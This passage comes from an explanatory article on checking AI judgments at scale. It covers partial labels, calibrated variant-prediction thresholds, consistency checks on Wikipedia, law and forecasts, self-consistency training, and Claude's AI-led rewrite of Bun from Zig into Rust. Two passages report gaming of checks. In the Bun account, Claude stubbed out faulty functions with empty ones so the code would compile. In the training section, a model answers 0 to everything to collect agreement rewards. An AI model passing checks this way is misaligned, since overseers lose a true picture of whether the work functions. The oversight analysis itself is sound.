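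Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, also used complementary labels to improve AI agents. Each proposed many workflows (sequences of steps for a model to follow) and used the labels to score them. The best workflow from each program reached 47.2% on difficult science questions. The best workflows reached 88.1% and 86.8% on mathematics, and 67.8% and 68.9% on the medical abstracts. These workflows beat the ones that people had designed by hand. The best ADAS workflow for the abstracts first listed the medical principles in the text and then used them to choose a disease.

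These results are for the better of two scoring methods, *q* itself and the corrected accuracy. The corrected score lowered ADAS's result on the science questions from 47.2% to 42.4% but raised it on the medical abstracts from 61.6% to 67.8%. The researchers attribute this to extra noise in the corrected score. But on the same labels, the two scores always rank workflows in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to chance or to how the search programs respond to larger or smaller numbers.

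### What partial labels assume

The method needs a fixed list of possible answers. A legislature could ask which of ten agencies has to enforce each provision, and a lawyer from each agency could say when theirs does not. The method can't be used to ask what a provision means, because nobody can list every possible reading. It also adds nothing when the question is whether a provision creates a crime, since ruling out "no" leaves only "yes". Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into lists. For example, the engineers responsible for each part of a program could say whether a bug comes from their part.

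Each answer also needs exactly one specialist, but two agencies may share responsibility for a provision, and then both lawyers would be right to claim it.

Specialists must be reliable when they rule out an answer. If they wrongly rejected one in ten of the cases that belong to their own field, a model choosing among ten options with 80% accuracy would appear to be about 72% accurate, and more labels would not correct the estimate.

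The overseer could catch many of these problems by asking every specialist, instead of just one, about each item in a small sample. Exactly one specialist should say yes. If nobody does, the list is missing an answer or somebody has wrongly rejected a case. If two do, their fields overlap.

### Experts who set a rule

Some corpora are too large for one person to review, even at one minute per question. AlphaMissense, an AI model from Google DeepMind, scores missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that harm is more likely. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that the model had classified 89% of the 71 million possible missense variants as likely harmful or likely harmless, while human experts had confirmed only 0.1%. At five minutes each, one person would need almost 3,000 working years to review them all. *Google DeepMind publishes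 AI-powered predictions* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has since released predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the genome.

Geneticists deal with this by deciding in advance how much a score should count. Under guidelines that two US professional associations published in 2015, a laboratory gathers several kinds of evidence about a variant, such as family histories, laboratory experiments, its frequency in the population and the output of prediction software. Each piece has a strength, and the laboratory combines them to place the variant in one of five classes, from benign through "uncertain significance" to pathogenic (disease-causing). Expert panels at ClinGen, a US program that sets standards for this work, adapt the guidelines to particular genes. The US Food and Drug Administration recognizes the panels' process.

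The 2015 guidelines counted software predictions only as the weakest level of evidence, and only if several programs agreed. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) objected that many of the programs overlap, and some even use each other's scores, so their agreement could be misleading.

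Pejaver and colleagues instead measured how strongly each program's score indicates that a variant is harmful. They used 11,834 variants that ClinVar submitters had classified, excluding any they knew the programs had trained on. For each score, they looked at how many of the variants with similar scores were harmful. They then adjusted for the fact that harmful variants are much rarer in the population than in ClinVar. They estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful, or odds of about 0.046 to 1.

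In their system, each point of evidence multiplies those odds by 2.4. "Supporting" evidence is worth one point, "moderate" two, "strong" four and "very strong" eight. Strong evidence therefore multiplies the odds by about 33.5, raising them to 1.55 to 1, or a 61% chance that the variant is harmful. A laboratory needs 90%, or about six points, to call a variant "likely pathogenic", so one piece of strong evidence isn't enough by itself.

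Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) used the same method to set thresholds for AlphaMissense in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*.

| AlphaMissense score | Direction | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 or higher | Harmful | Strong | +4 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | Harmful | Between moderate and strong | +3 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | Harmful | Moderate | +2 |
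| 0.792 to 0.905 | Harmful | Supporting | +1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | Neither | None | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | Harmless | Supporting | −1 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | Harmless | Moderate | −2 |
| 0.070 or lower | Harmless | Between moderate and strong | −3 |

These seven cut-offs replace millions of separate decisions. They are also stricter than the developers' own. Google DeepMind labels a variant "likely pathogenic" above 0.564, but a score of 0.6 or 0.7 counts as no evidence under the calibrated cut-offs. ClinGen also tells laboratories to choose one program in advance, which stops them from trying several and reporting whichever gives the answer they expected.

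Panels can make the rule more specific. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* (Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one panel's rule for *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer. The panel counts a score of 0.28 or more from a program called BayesDel as evidence that a variant is harmful, and a score of 0.15 or less as evidence that it is harmless, but only in three regions of the protein. Elsewhere, the panel ignores the score and treats the variant's location as strong evidence that it is harmless. All 38 missense variants that the panel had classified as pathogenic were in two of the three regions.

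One rule of this kind settles many cases, so a mistake in the rule could lead to mistakes in many of them. Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues suspect that other regions of the protein may matter too. If they do, the panel would have to correct the rule and laboratories would have to reapply it.

The same study compared the programs on 1,519 variants whose effects had been measured in a laboratory experiment. BayesDel gave no evidence either way for 14% of them, compared with 5% for AlphaMissense. However, the researchers had picked AlphaMissense's cut-offs using these same variants, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

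### What the thresholds changed

About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are still uncertain (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*). Better use of software has so far resolved only a small share of such cases. In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied ClinGen's thresholds to about 5,700 uncertain variants that a Toronto children's hospital had reported, replacing any original software evidence and keeping everything else the same.

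The median share of variants that changed class was 5%. It was about 7% with VARITY, the most effective of the eight programs, and 1% with PolyPhen-2, one of the oldest. Six variants became benign, none became pathogenic, and the rest of those that changed became "likely benign" or "likely pathogenic". When two programs both moved a variant out of the uncertain class, they nearly always moved it in the same direction, but this measure of agreement leaves out variants that only one of them moved.

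Some geneticists had worried that the new thresholds would produce too many strong scores. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people in rare disease research and found that software gave strong evidence of harm for a median of one variant per person. The maximum was four, which a specialist could review by hand.

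A single set of thresholds for all genes also fits some genes badly. In *MSH2*, a gene linked to cancer, the general thresholds for a program called REVEL gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of known variants. Chen and colleagues raised this to 93% by setting thresholds for that gene alone, although they seem to have measured this on the same variants they used to set the thresholds. Only 132 genes had enough known variants for this approach. For 2,637 others, they pooled parts of different proteins that had similar patterns of scores.

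They then tested the gene-specific thresholds on 787 variants that ClinGen panels had classified. Replacing the panels' software evidence with their own reduced the number of uncertain variants from 135 to 103, and no variant switched between harmful and harmless. That reduction isn't necessarily an improvement, since a rule that classified variants on too little evidence would also leave fewer uncertain. Their other test is more convincing. It used variants in 16 genes that could be classified from the panels' other evidence alone, and REVEL's new evidence agreed with 83% to 100% of those classifications, depending on the gene.

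A panel's verdict also has to reach the people who need it. *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants* checked 944 variants that Australian family cancer centers had recorded as uncertain. For about 20% of them, ClinVar already had a definite verdict from an expert panel, usually that the variant was harmless.

### Disagreements with ClinVar

*Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* (Lindquist, Darrah and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaMissense with ClinVar on 4,204 variants in genes for inherited eye diseases. The model identified 79.4% of the variants that ClinVar listed as harmful and 94.1% of those it listed as harmless. Of the variants the model called harmful, ClinVar listed 9.6% as harmless.

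These figures leave out 379 variants that the model marked as ambiguous. When the researchers counted those as mistakes, the model detected 69.7% of the harmful variants and cleared 87.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers also used the developers' cut-offs rather than ClinGen's. In four of the most important genes, the model raised no false alarms, but one of those genes had only a single harmless variant to test.

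When two programs disagree, an overseer can leave the question open. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Linga, Ibrahim and Al-Dewik, 2026) sorted 1,092 uncertain variants in the *LDLR* gene. The system classed 485 as leaning harmful and 268 as leaning harmless. It set aside another 170 because REVEL and AlphaMissense gave opposite predictions, and left 169 unresolved for other reasons. Specialists could start with the 170, since at least one of the two programs is probably wrong about each of them.

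This study also shows how easily people can misapply a rule. Linga and colleagues counted any AlphaMissense score of at least 0.564 as supporting evidence of harm, more than a year after Bergquist and colleagues had found that cut-off too low. When the two programs agreed, Linga's team used whichever gave the stronger evidence, although ClinGen recommends choosing a single program in advance. An overseer who has approved a rule should therefore check periodically how people are applying it.

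### When predictions shape the answer key

A comparison with ClinVar is a fair test only if the program didn't influence ClinVar. Suppose a laboratory calls a variant harmful partly because of the program's score and submits that verdict to ClinVar. A researcher who later tests the program against ClinVar will count the match as a success. If laboratories had adopted the program's answer for 30% of variants, a program that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right 86% of the time.

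The problem may be getting worse. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* points out that the newer recommendations give software more weight, so software may have influenced the most recent classifications. If a program does well in tests, more laboratories may rely on it, which would make its next test less informative.

Programs can also learn the answers during training. *From conservation scores to language models* describes two ways this can happen. The same variant may appear in both the training data and the test, or the training data may include other variants from the same gene. In the second case, the program can do well just by learning that variants in that gene are usually harmful. Researchers can prevent this by grouping similar proteins and using each group only for training or only for testing.

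AlphaMissense wasn't trained on ClinVar's labels, but its training did use the frequency of variants in the population as a rough guide. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* says this could give it an advantage on harmless variants. Laboratories also treat a high frequency as evidence that a variant is harmless, so AlphaMissense's predictions may match ClinVar's labels partly because both draw on population frequency.

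Linga and colleagues trained without the variants that an expert panel had reviewed, then used those variants as a test. This is better than testing on ordinary ClinVar entries, but panels use software scores too. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the panels' other evidence separately, which was possible only because ClinGen records every piece of evidence behind a panel's verdict.

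Laboratory experiments that measure the effects of thousands of variants at once are another independent source. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* recommends them for comparing programs but warns that an experiment may measure a function that has little to do with the disease, or may not reproduce conditions in the affected tissue.

### Errors between two fields

Some errors survive because each specialist sees only part of the problem. Some variants in *APOB* can cause high cholesterol and others can cause low cholesterol, but the review of cholesterol genes found that submitters had wrongly linked over 60% of the *APOB* variants in ClinVar to both conditions. An expert on high cholesterol could check the part of an entry about that condition and never question the other part. The review advises anyone who submits or looks up a variant to check that the entry names the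 right disease.

Another gap lies between expertise in proteins and expertise in RNA. A missense variant, a DNA change that swaps one amino acid for another, may look harmless to a protein specialist if the two amino acids are similar. But the same change can disrupt splicing, in which the cell cuts and rejoins RNA before using it to make a protein. Pejaver and colleagues didn't calibrate any programs designed to detect this. Linga and colleagues added a separate check for splicing, which flagged 200 of 636 variants, but they applied it only to variants outside the protein-coding parts of the gene. A missense variant that disrupts splicing could therefore still go undetected.

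Errors can also arise from how two variants combine. Lindquist and colleagues studied a patient with an inherited eye disease that usually requires a fault in both copies of the gene *ABCA4*. The patient had only one known harmful variant. Using a sequencing method that shows which variants are on the same copy, they found a second variant that may weaken the protein slightly. AlphaMissense had predicted that this variant was benign, which may be nearly true of the variant alone. Changing the thresholds wouldn't solve this, because AlphaMissense scores each variant separately.

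Panels reduce these errors by putting family histories, experiments, population data and software scores in one record, so that someone may notice when they conflict. They can also add a separate check for a known gap such as splicing. Neither measure helps much when each part looks right to the specialists responsible for it. Before the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, an overseer could have asked the engineers behind each program separately whether their part was at fault, and all of them might have honestly answered that it worked as they intended.

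Overseers can make somebody responsible for the boundaries between fields by having specialists from each pair of fields review a sample of connected items together. Ten fields have 45 pairs, which is manageable. The US Code has 53 titles in use, which form 1,378 pairs, and if two lawyers spent a day on each pair, the work would take about 11 years of lawyers' working time. A sensible starting point would be the titles that cite each other most, along with any items that every specialist has said are outside their field.

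## Comparing the judgments with one another

A computer can help look for conflicts between fields by comparing a model's judgments with one another, or with the rest of the corpus, and reporting any contradictions. This doesn't require an answer key, because two contradictory statements can't both be true.

### What a contradiction proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) argues that when people can't check whether a model's answers are correct, they can still find mistakes by checking whether the answers contradict one another. For example, a model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting past the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. An overseer can see this without knowing how good the team is.

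For a legal code, the argument goes as follows:

1. The model judges that a provision creates a crime.
2. In answer to another question, the model judges that nobody can be convicted of a crime under that provision.
3. Both judgments concern the same text on the same date, and "crime" means the same thing in both.
4. Two statements that contradict each other can't both be true.
5. Therefore, at least one of the judgments is wrong.

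Many false alarms occur when the third premise fails. For example, one article may give a country's population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, and a reader has to decide whether somebody rounded the number.

A contradiction between two judgments doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. Finding no contradictions doesn't show that the judgments are right, or even that they are consistent. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample proves a model inconsistent, but proving it consistent is usually too hard.

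### When agreement is evidence

As with the copied protein annotations, agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose a Wikipedia editor writes that a bridge opened in 1913, when it opened in 1931, and other editors copy the date into ten articles. Comparing all 45 pairs of those articles would reveal no conflict. If an eleventh article has the right date, it contradicts all ten, and an editor who then looks up the original source will find the mistake. But a system that settled conflicts by majority vote would change the one correct date to 1913. If the system had good records of where each date came from, it could count the ten copies as one source.

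A model that is consistently wrong is just as hard to catch. If it treats every fine as a criminal penalty, its judgments on thousands of civil provisions will all agree. An overseer might expose the mistake by asking which court hears such cases, since the model may correctly answer that a civil court does. But if it answers that a criminal court does, its answers will still be consistent.

People can also be consistently wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison task on which the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set, where guessing would have scored about 50%.

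Asking one model the same question many times doesn't provide independent sources either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This makes a repeated answer weaker evidence that the model is right.

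### Choosing what to compare

Comparing every pair of statements is as impractical for an encyclopedia as for a legal code. Estimates in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) imply that the English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts, or almost 3 quintillion pairs.

Systems therefore search for likely conflicts first. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. For each fact, the system looks up perhaps 20 of the closest passages, and a language model compares the fact with only those. This reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 60 million.

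However, the system will miss a conflict if the other passage ranks 21st or describes the same thing in very different words. Some conflicts also involve more than two passages. Wikipedia's article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article said that this sentence was on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated the seal to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The conflict is clear only when someone reads all three. Finding no contradiction may therefore mean only that the system didn't retrieve the right passages.

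### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that looks for contradictions in Wikipedia. It checks one fact at a time, alternating between searching and reasoning so that what it finds in one search can guide the next. In tests, it could take up to ten steps and retrieve 15 passages per search. An ordinary fact-checking program can stop when it finds a passage that supports a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep looking for one that contradicts it.

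CLAIRE also has two tools for avoiding misunderstandings. One explains specialized terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. The other distinguishes people or things with similar names. For example, one article says that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, and another says that Jonathan Browning, a gunsmith, was born in 1805. The articles don't contradict each other, because the gunsmith had a son with the same name. CLAIRE gives each fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows the evidence to a person, who makes the final decision.

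To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23. At least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts therefore contradict something else in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate could be above 5.0%, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts.

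The 3.3% isn't an error rate either, because it can include correct facts that contradict wrong ones elsewhere, and it leaves out every error that nothing in Wikipedia contradicts.

The researchers also give figures by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, which don't fit an overall rate of 3.3%. An appendix describes these figures as the distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims" but doesn't give the number of claims in each subject, so they aren't evidence that history articles are less reliable.

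Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect tests of AI models. FEVEROUS is a set of claims for testing fact-checking systems, and 7.3% of the claims it lists as supported by Wikipedia conflict with something else in Wikipedia. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, the figure was 4.0%. A model that relied on a conflicting passage could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors then tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes using it to look for contradictions in one article, and 30 minutes searching another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. But the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. The editors' complaints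 included slow processing and false alarms.

CLAIRE works less well without human reviewers. In a test on 478 facts that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 75.1%. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. Two simpler systems scored 73.0% and 72.2%. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

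The other published scores imply that CLAIRE found about 86% of the inconsistent facts in this test, and that about 59% of the facts it flagged were inconsistent. The 86% is probably too high, because the people who labeled the facts relied on CLAIRE's search results. They would probably have labeled a fact as consistent if CLAIRE had failed to retrieve the passage that contradicted it. Reviewing a random sample of the 656 unflagged facts with a different search method would give a better estimate of how many inconsistent facts CLAIRE misses.

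Many false alarms came from CLAIRE treating differences that didn't matter as contradictions, such as rounded numbers, translated titles or figures from different years. It could also confuse what somebody believes with what is true, for example by treating "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as contradictory.

Human review is also slow, and the annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. If CLAIRE flagged facts across all of Wikipedia at the same rate as in the sample, it would flag about 150 million, and one person would need about 8,000 working years to review them. Wikipedia's editors could start with its most important articles, but they would still need other methods to decide which contradictions are worth their time.

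### Turning a tax law into logic

Contradictions in law can be harder to recognize, because two rules may conflict only in certain circumstances. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) studied one such conflict, which the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified in Section 121 of the US tax code.

Section 121 lets a married couple who file a joint return exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax when they sell their home. They normally must meet requirements that include two years of use. If they sell early because of a new job, they get a reduced exclusion. The statute applies the reduction to one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which limit applies when only one spouse meets the requirements.

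In the test case, the husband qualifies fully, but the wife has lived in the house for only 12 of the required 24 months. If the law treats them separately, he can exclude $250,000 and she can exclude half of that, for a total of $375,000. If it treats them jointly, they can exclude half of $500,000, or $250,000.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o to find the conflict. It failed when they asked for any inconsistencies in the section, and again when they added that two rules sometimes gave different results. It succeeded only when they pointed to the phrase "whichever is applicable". They then gave it the same three prompts along with logical rules based on the statute. It again succeeded only with the third prompt, and this time it overlooked one of the relevant provisions.

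They also wrote the rules as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The program calculated the exclusion under both readings and reported a conflict whenever the results differed. It found the conflict every time, and could also search for new cases. In one series, it varied how recently one spouse had used the exclusion before. If this was *P* months ago, where *P* is less than 24, the separate reading gives the couple

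$250,000 × (1 − *P*/24)

more than the joint reading. At one month the difference is almost $240,000, and from 24 months on there is none. A language model asked about a few example couples could easily miss this pattern.

But the program could compare the two readings only because people had told it about both. An earlier version contained just the separate reading, so it couldn't find the conflict at all. It also had three other translation errors:

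- It reduced the exclusion for some couples who had met the two-year requirement.
- It based the reduction only on how long they had used the house, when the law requires the shortest of three periods.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

GPT-5 found these four errors by comparing the program with Lawsky's earlier translation of the same section. Most of the tax code has no earlier translation. The researchers later confirmed that the corrected program gave the same results as Lawsky's, but this wasn't an independent check, since they had used Lawsky's translation to correct it. The program's repeatability didn't help reveal the errors either, because a wrong translation gives the same wrong answer every time.

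Somebody who understands both the statute and the program therefore has to check the translation. This may be worthwhile for a tax rule that affects many people, but it would be an enormous task for all 60,000 or so sections of the US Code. The study was also very small, with one section, one known conflict and one grader. A federal regulation had already settled the question in favor of the separate reading.

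### Questions whose answers must fit together

Overseers can also look for contradictions by asking a model questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.25 when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board. A program that searched for these failures found up to nine times as many as random testing did. In another test, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

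In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such checks to forecasts. The simplest tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. They measured each violation by how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The researchers counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the simplest check on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites.

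More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But other checks predicted accuracy poorly, and some of the correlations were negative. More capable models may do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

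Newer models usually pass the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models' answers reflected, for example, the fact that only one of several mutually exclusive outcomes can happen. But inconsistencies can return when several models each do part of the work. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different models each gave the probability of one outcome. Their probabilities for which party would win the New York governorship added up to 134%, and those for the number of global health emergencies in 2026 added up to 71%. An overseer who divides a legal code among several models should expect similar inconsistencies.

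Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder kind of question, in which they had to infer something hidden. In one example, several newspapers disagree about whether a factory will close, and one of them may be either careful or careless. The correct probabilities, given the newspapers' past records, are:

- 25.8% that this newspaper is careful
- 11.4% that the factory closes if the newspaper is careful
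- 37.4% that the factory closes if the newspaper is careless

The overall chance that the factory closes must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. Potash asked for each probability separately and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one calculated from its other answers.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, and answers with a large gap had about two to five times the error of consistent ones. An overseer could therefore use the gaps to decide which answers to review, but not to decide which of the two answers to trust. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

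Some of the inconsistencies disappeared when Potash reworded the question, which suggests that averaging several answers would help. Others persisted, and longer reasoning didn't reduce them.

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer might train a model to avoid contradictions. This can make its judgments consistent without making them more accurate. For example, suppose a model judges correctly that one provision is civil and wrongly that a closely related one is criminal. It can resolve the contradiction by classifying both as criminal. An overseer who compares the judgments will find no contradiction, although the model now makes two errors instead of one.

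Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate will win by at least 1% and a 50% chance that they will win by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to make both forecasts 45%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the change makes it less accurate.

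Researchers tested several ways of reconciling real forecasts by GPT-5.1. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. Making the smallest possible changes also removed every contradiction and improved accuracy by about 3%. The most accurate method was a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved accuracy by 9%, although it reduced inconsistency by only 82% to 90%. But its training also rewarded it for predicting actual outcomes, which requires known answers.

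Without using known answers, Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by adjusting them until they passed particular checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

Developers also train models to agree with themselves. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual method. The model answers a question several times, a program finds the most common answer, and training rewards every attempt that gave it. This often helps at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from this and similar methods consistently rose and then fell. These methods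 strengthen the preferences the model already has, so they work when its confident answers tend to be right and fail badly when those answers tend to be wrong.

In the extreme case, the model learns to give the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar should be added to a solution, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem that it had solved correctly. Because all the attempts agreed, each earned the full reward. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version, in which agreement rose quickly during training without a matching improvement in accuracy.

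Training on majority answers can still work well if the errors are unrelated, because each training step combines many problems and unrelated errors mostly cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared training on majority answers with training on correct answers. On five models, both initially pushed the model in the same direction. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change that direction. But when the same share of labels was reversed by a single rule that favored some kinds of response over others, the errors added up and the training went the wrong way. Training on correct answers still gave better final results than training on majority answers.

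A model that mistakes every civil fine for a criminal penalty makes the second kind of error. Training it to agree with itself would probably strengthen the mistake. A developer who knows the correct answers for a random sample of provisions could detect this, because agreement would rise while accuracy on the sample stayed the same or fell.

Overseers can avoid some of these problems by sending each contradiction to a specialist, who reads the source and corrects the wrong judgment. They can also keep some consistency checks out of training, so that the model can't learn to pass them. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second AI to invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. This would make it harder for the model to pass by learning a few tricks, but it still wouldn't expose wrong judgments that are fully consistent with one another.

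## Checks that a computer can run

Judgments can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so it helps to check them against something else. For a codebase or a mathematical proof, people can often write a specification of the requirements in a form that a computer can test. The computer then checks every line, however many there are, so people need to examine only the specification and the checking program.

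### Tests, type checkers and proof checkers

Suppose a state pays unemployed workers half their former weekly wage, up to $500 a week, and an AI model has written a function that calculates the benefit.

A test runs the function on one example and compares the result with the right answer. For a wage of $600, the benefit should be $300. If the test passes, the function works for $600 and probably for similar wages. But a mistake in the cap would go unnoticed unless another test used a wage above $1,000. Tests can rarely cover every case. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all.

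A type checker reads the whole program without running it. Programmers give each value a type, such as dollars or weeks, and the checker rejects any line that mixes them up. This rules out one kind of error in every case, including those nobody thought to test. If the two programs behind the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter had exchanged values labeled with their units, a type checker could have rejected the mismatch. But a type checker would accept a function that paid 40% of the wage instead of half, because both are dollar amounts.

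A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. A person or an AI writes a proof that for every possible wage the function returns half the wage or $500, whichever is less. The checker then checks whether each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the function is right for every wage.

If the legislature had actually set the cap at $550, the function would be wrong but could still pass all of these checks, because the people who wrote the checks had the wrong figure.

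### How Claude rewrote Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code, its programming agent. In May 2026, Claude translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), is the fullest account. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer.

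In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to release memory, released it twice, or used it after releasing it, which caused leaks and crashes. The Rust compiler, which includes a type checker, rejects many of these mistakes and automates most of the cleanup.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust. Claude also worked out how long the program needs each piece of stored data, and then translated three files as a trial. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rest at once. Two more copies reviewed each piece of code without seeing the author's reasoning, with instructions to look for errors in the code.

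None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of tasks for Claude. Claude removed some of the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

The main check was Bun's own test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, calls this a crucial factor, because the existing tests could check whether the new version behaved the same way as the old one. On Debian, a version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing an actual result with an expected one. The macOS and Windows runs each had over a million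 assertions.

In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked himself that they were running.

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, and 11 days contain only 264 hours. Nobody read all of the code, but Sumner read the translation guide, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the Rust code with the original side by side.

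After merging the code, Bun's team first offered it as a trial version, so most users didn't have it yet. Claude Code switched to it on June 17. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the new code was already in wide use. Meanwhile, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began constantly fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, by feeding them large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they failed. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The first stable version came out on August 20 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

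### Bugs that passed the tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One involved assertions in Bun's own code. A Zig program always evaluates the expression inside an assertion, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes, along with its expression, from the version built for users. One of these expressions also added a file to a list that Bun needed to update a web page while a developer was editing it. The feature therefore worked in the test version but broke, in some cases, in the version users received.

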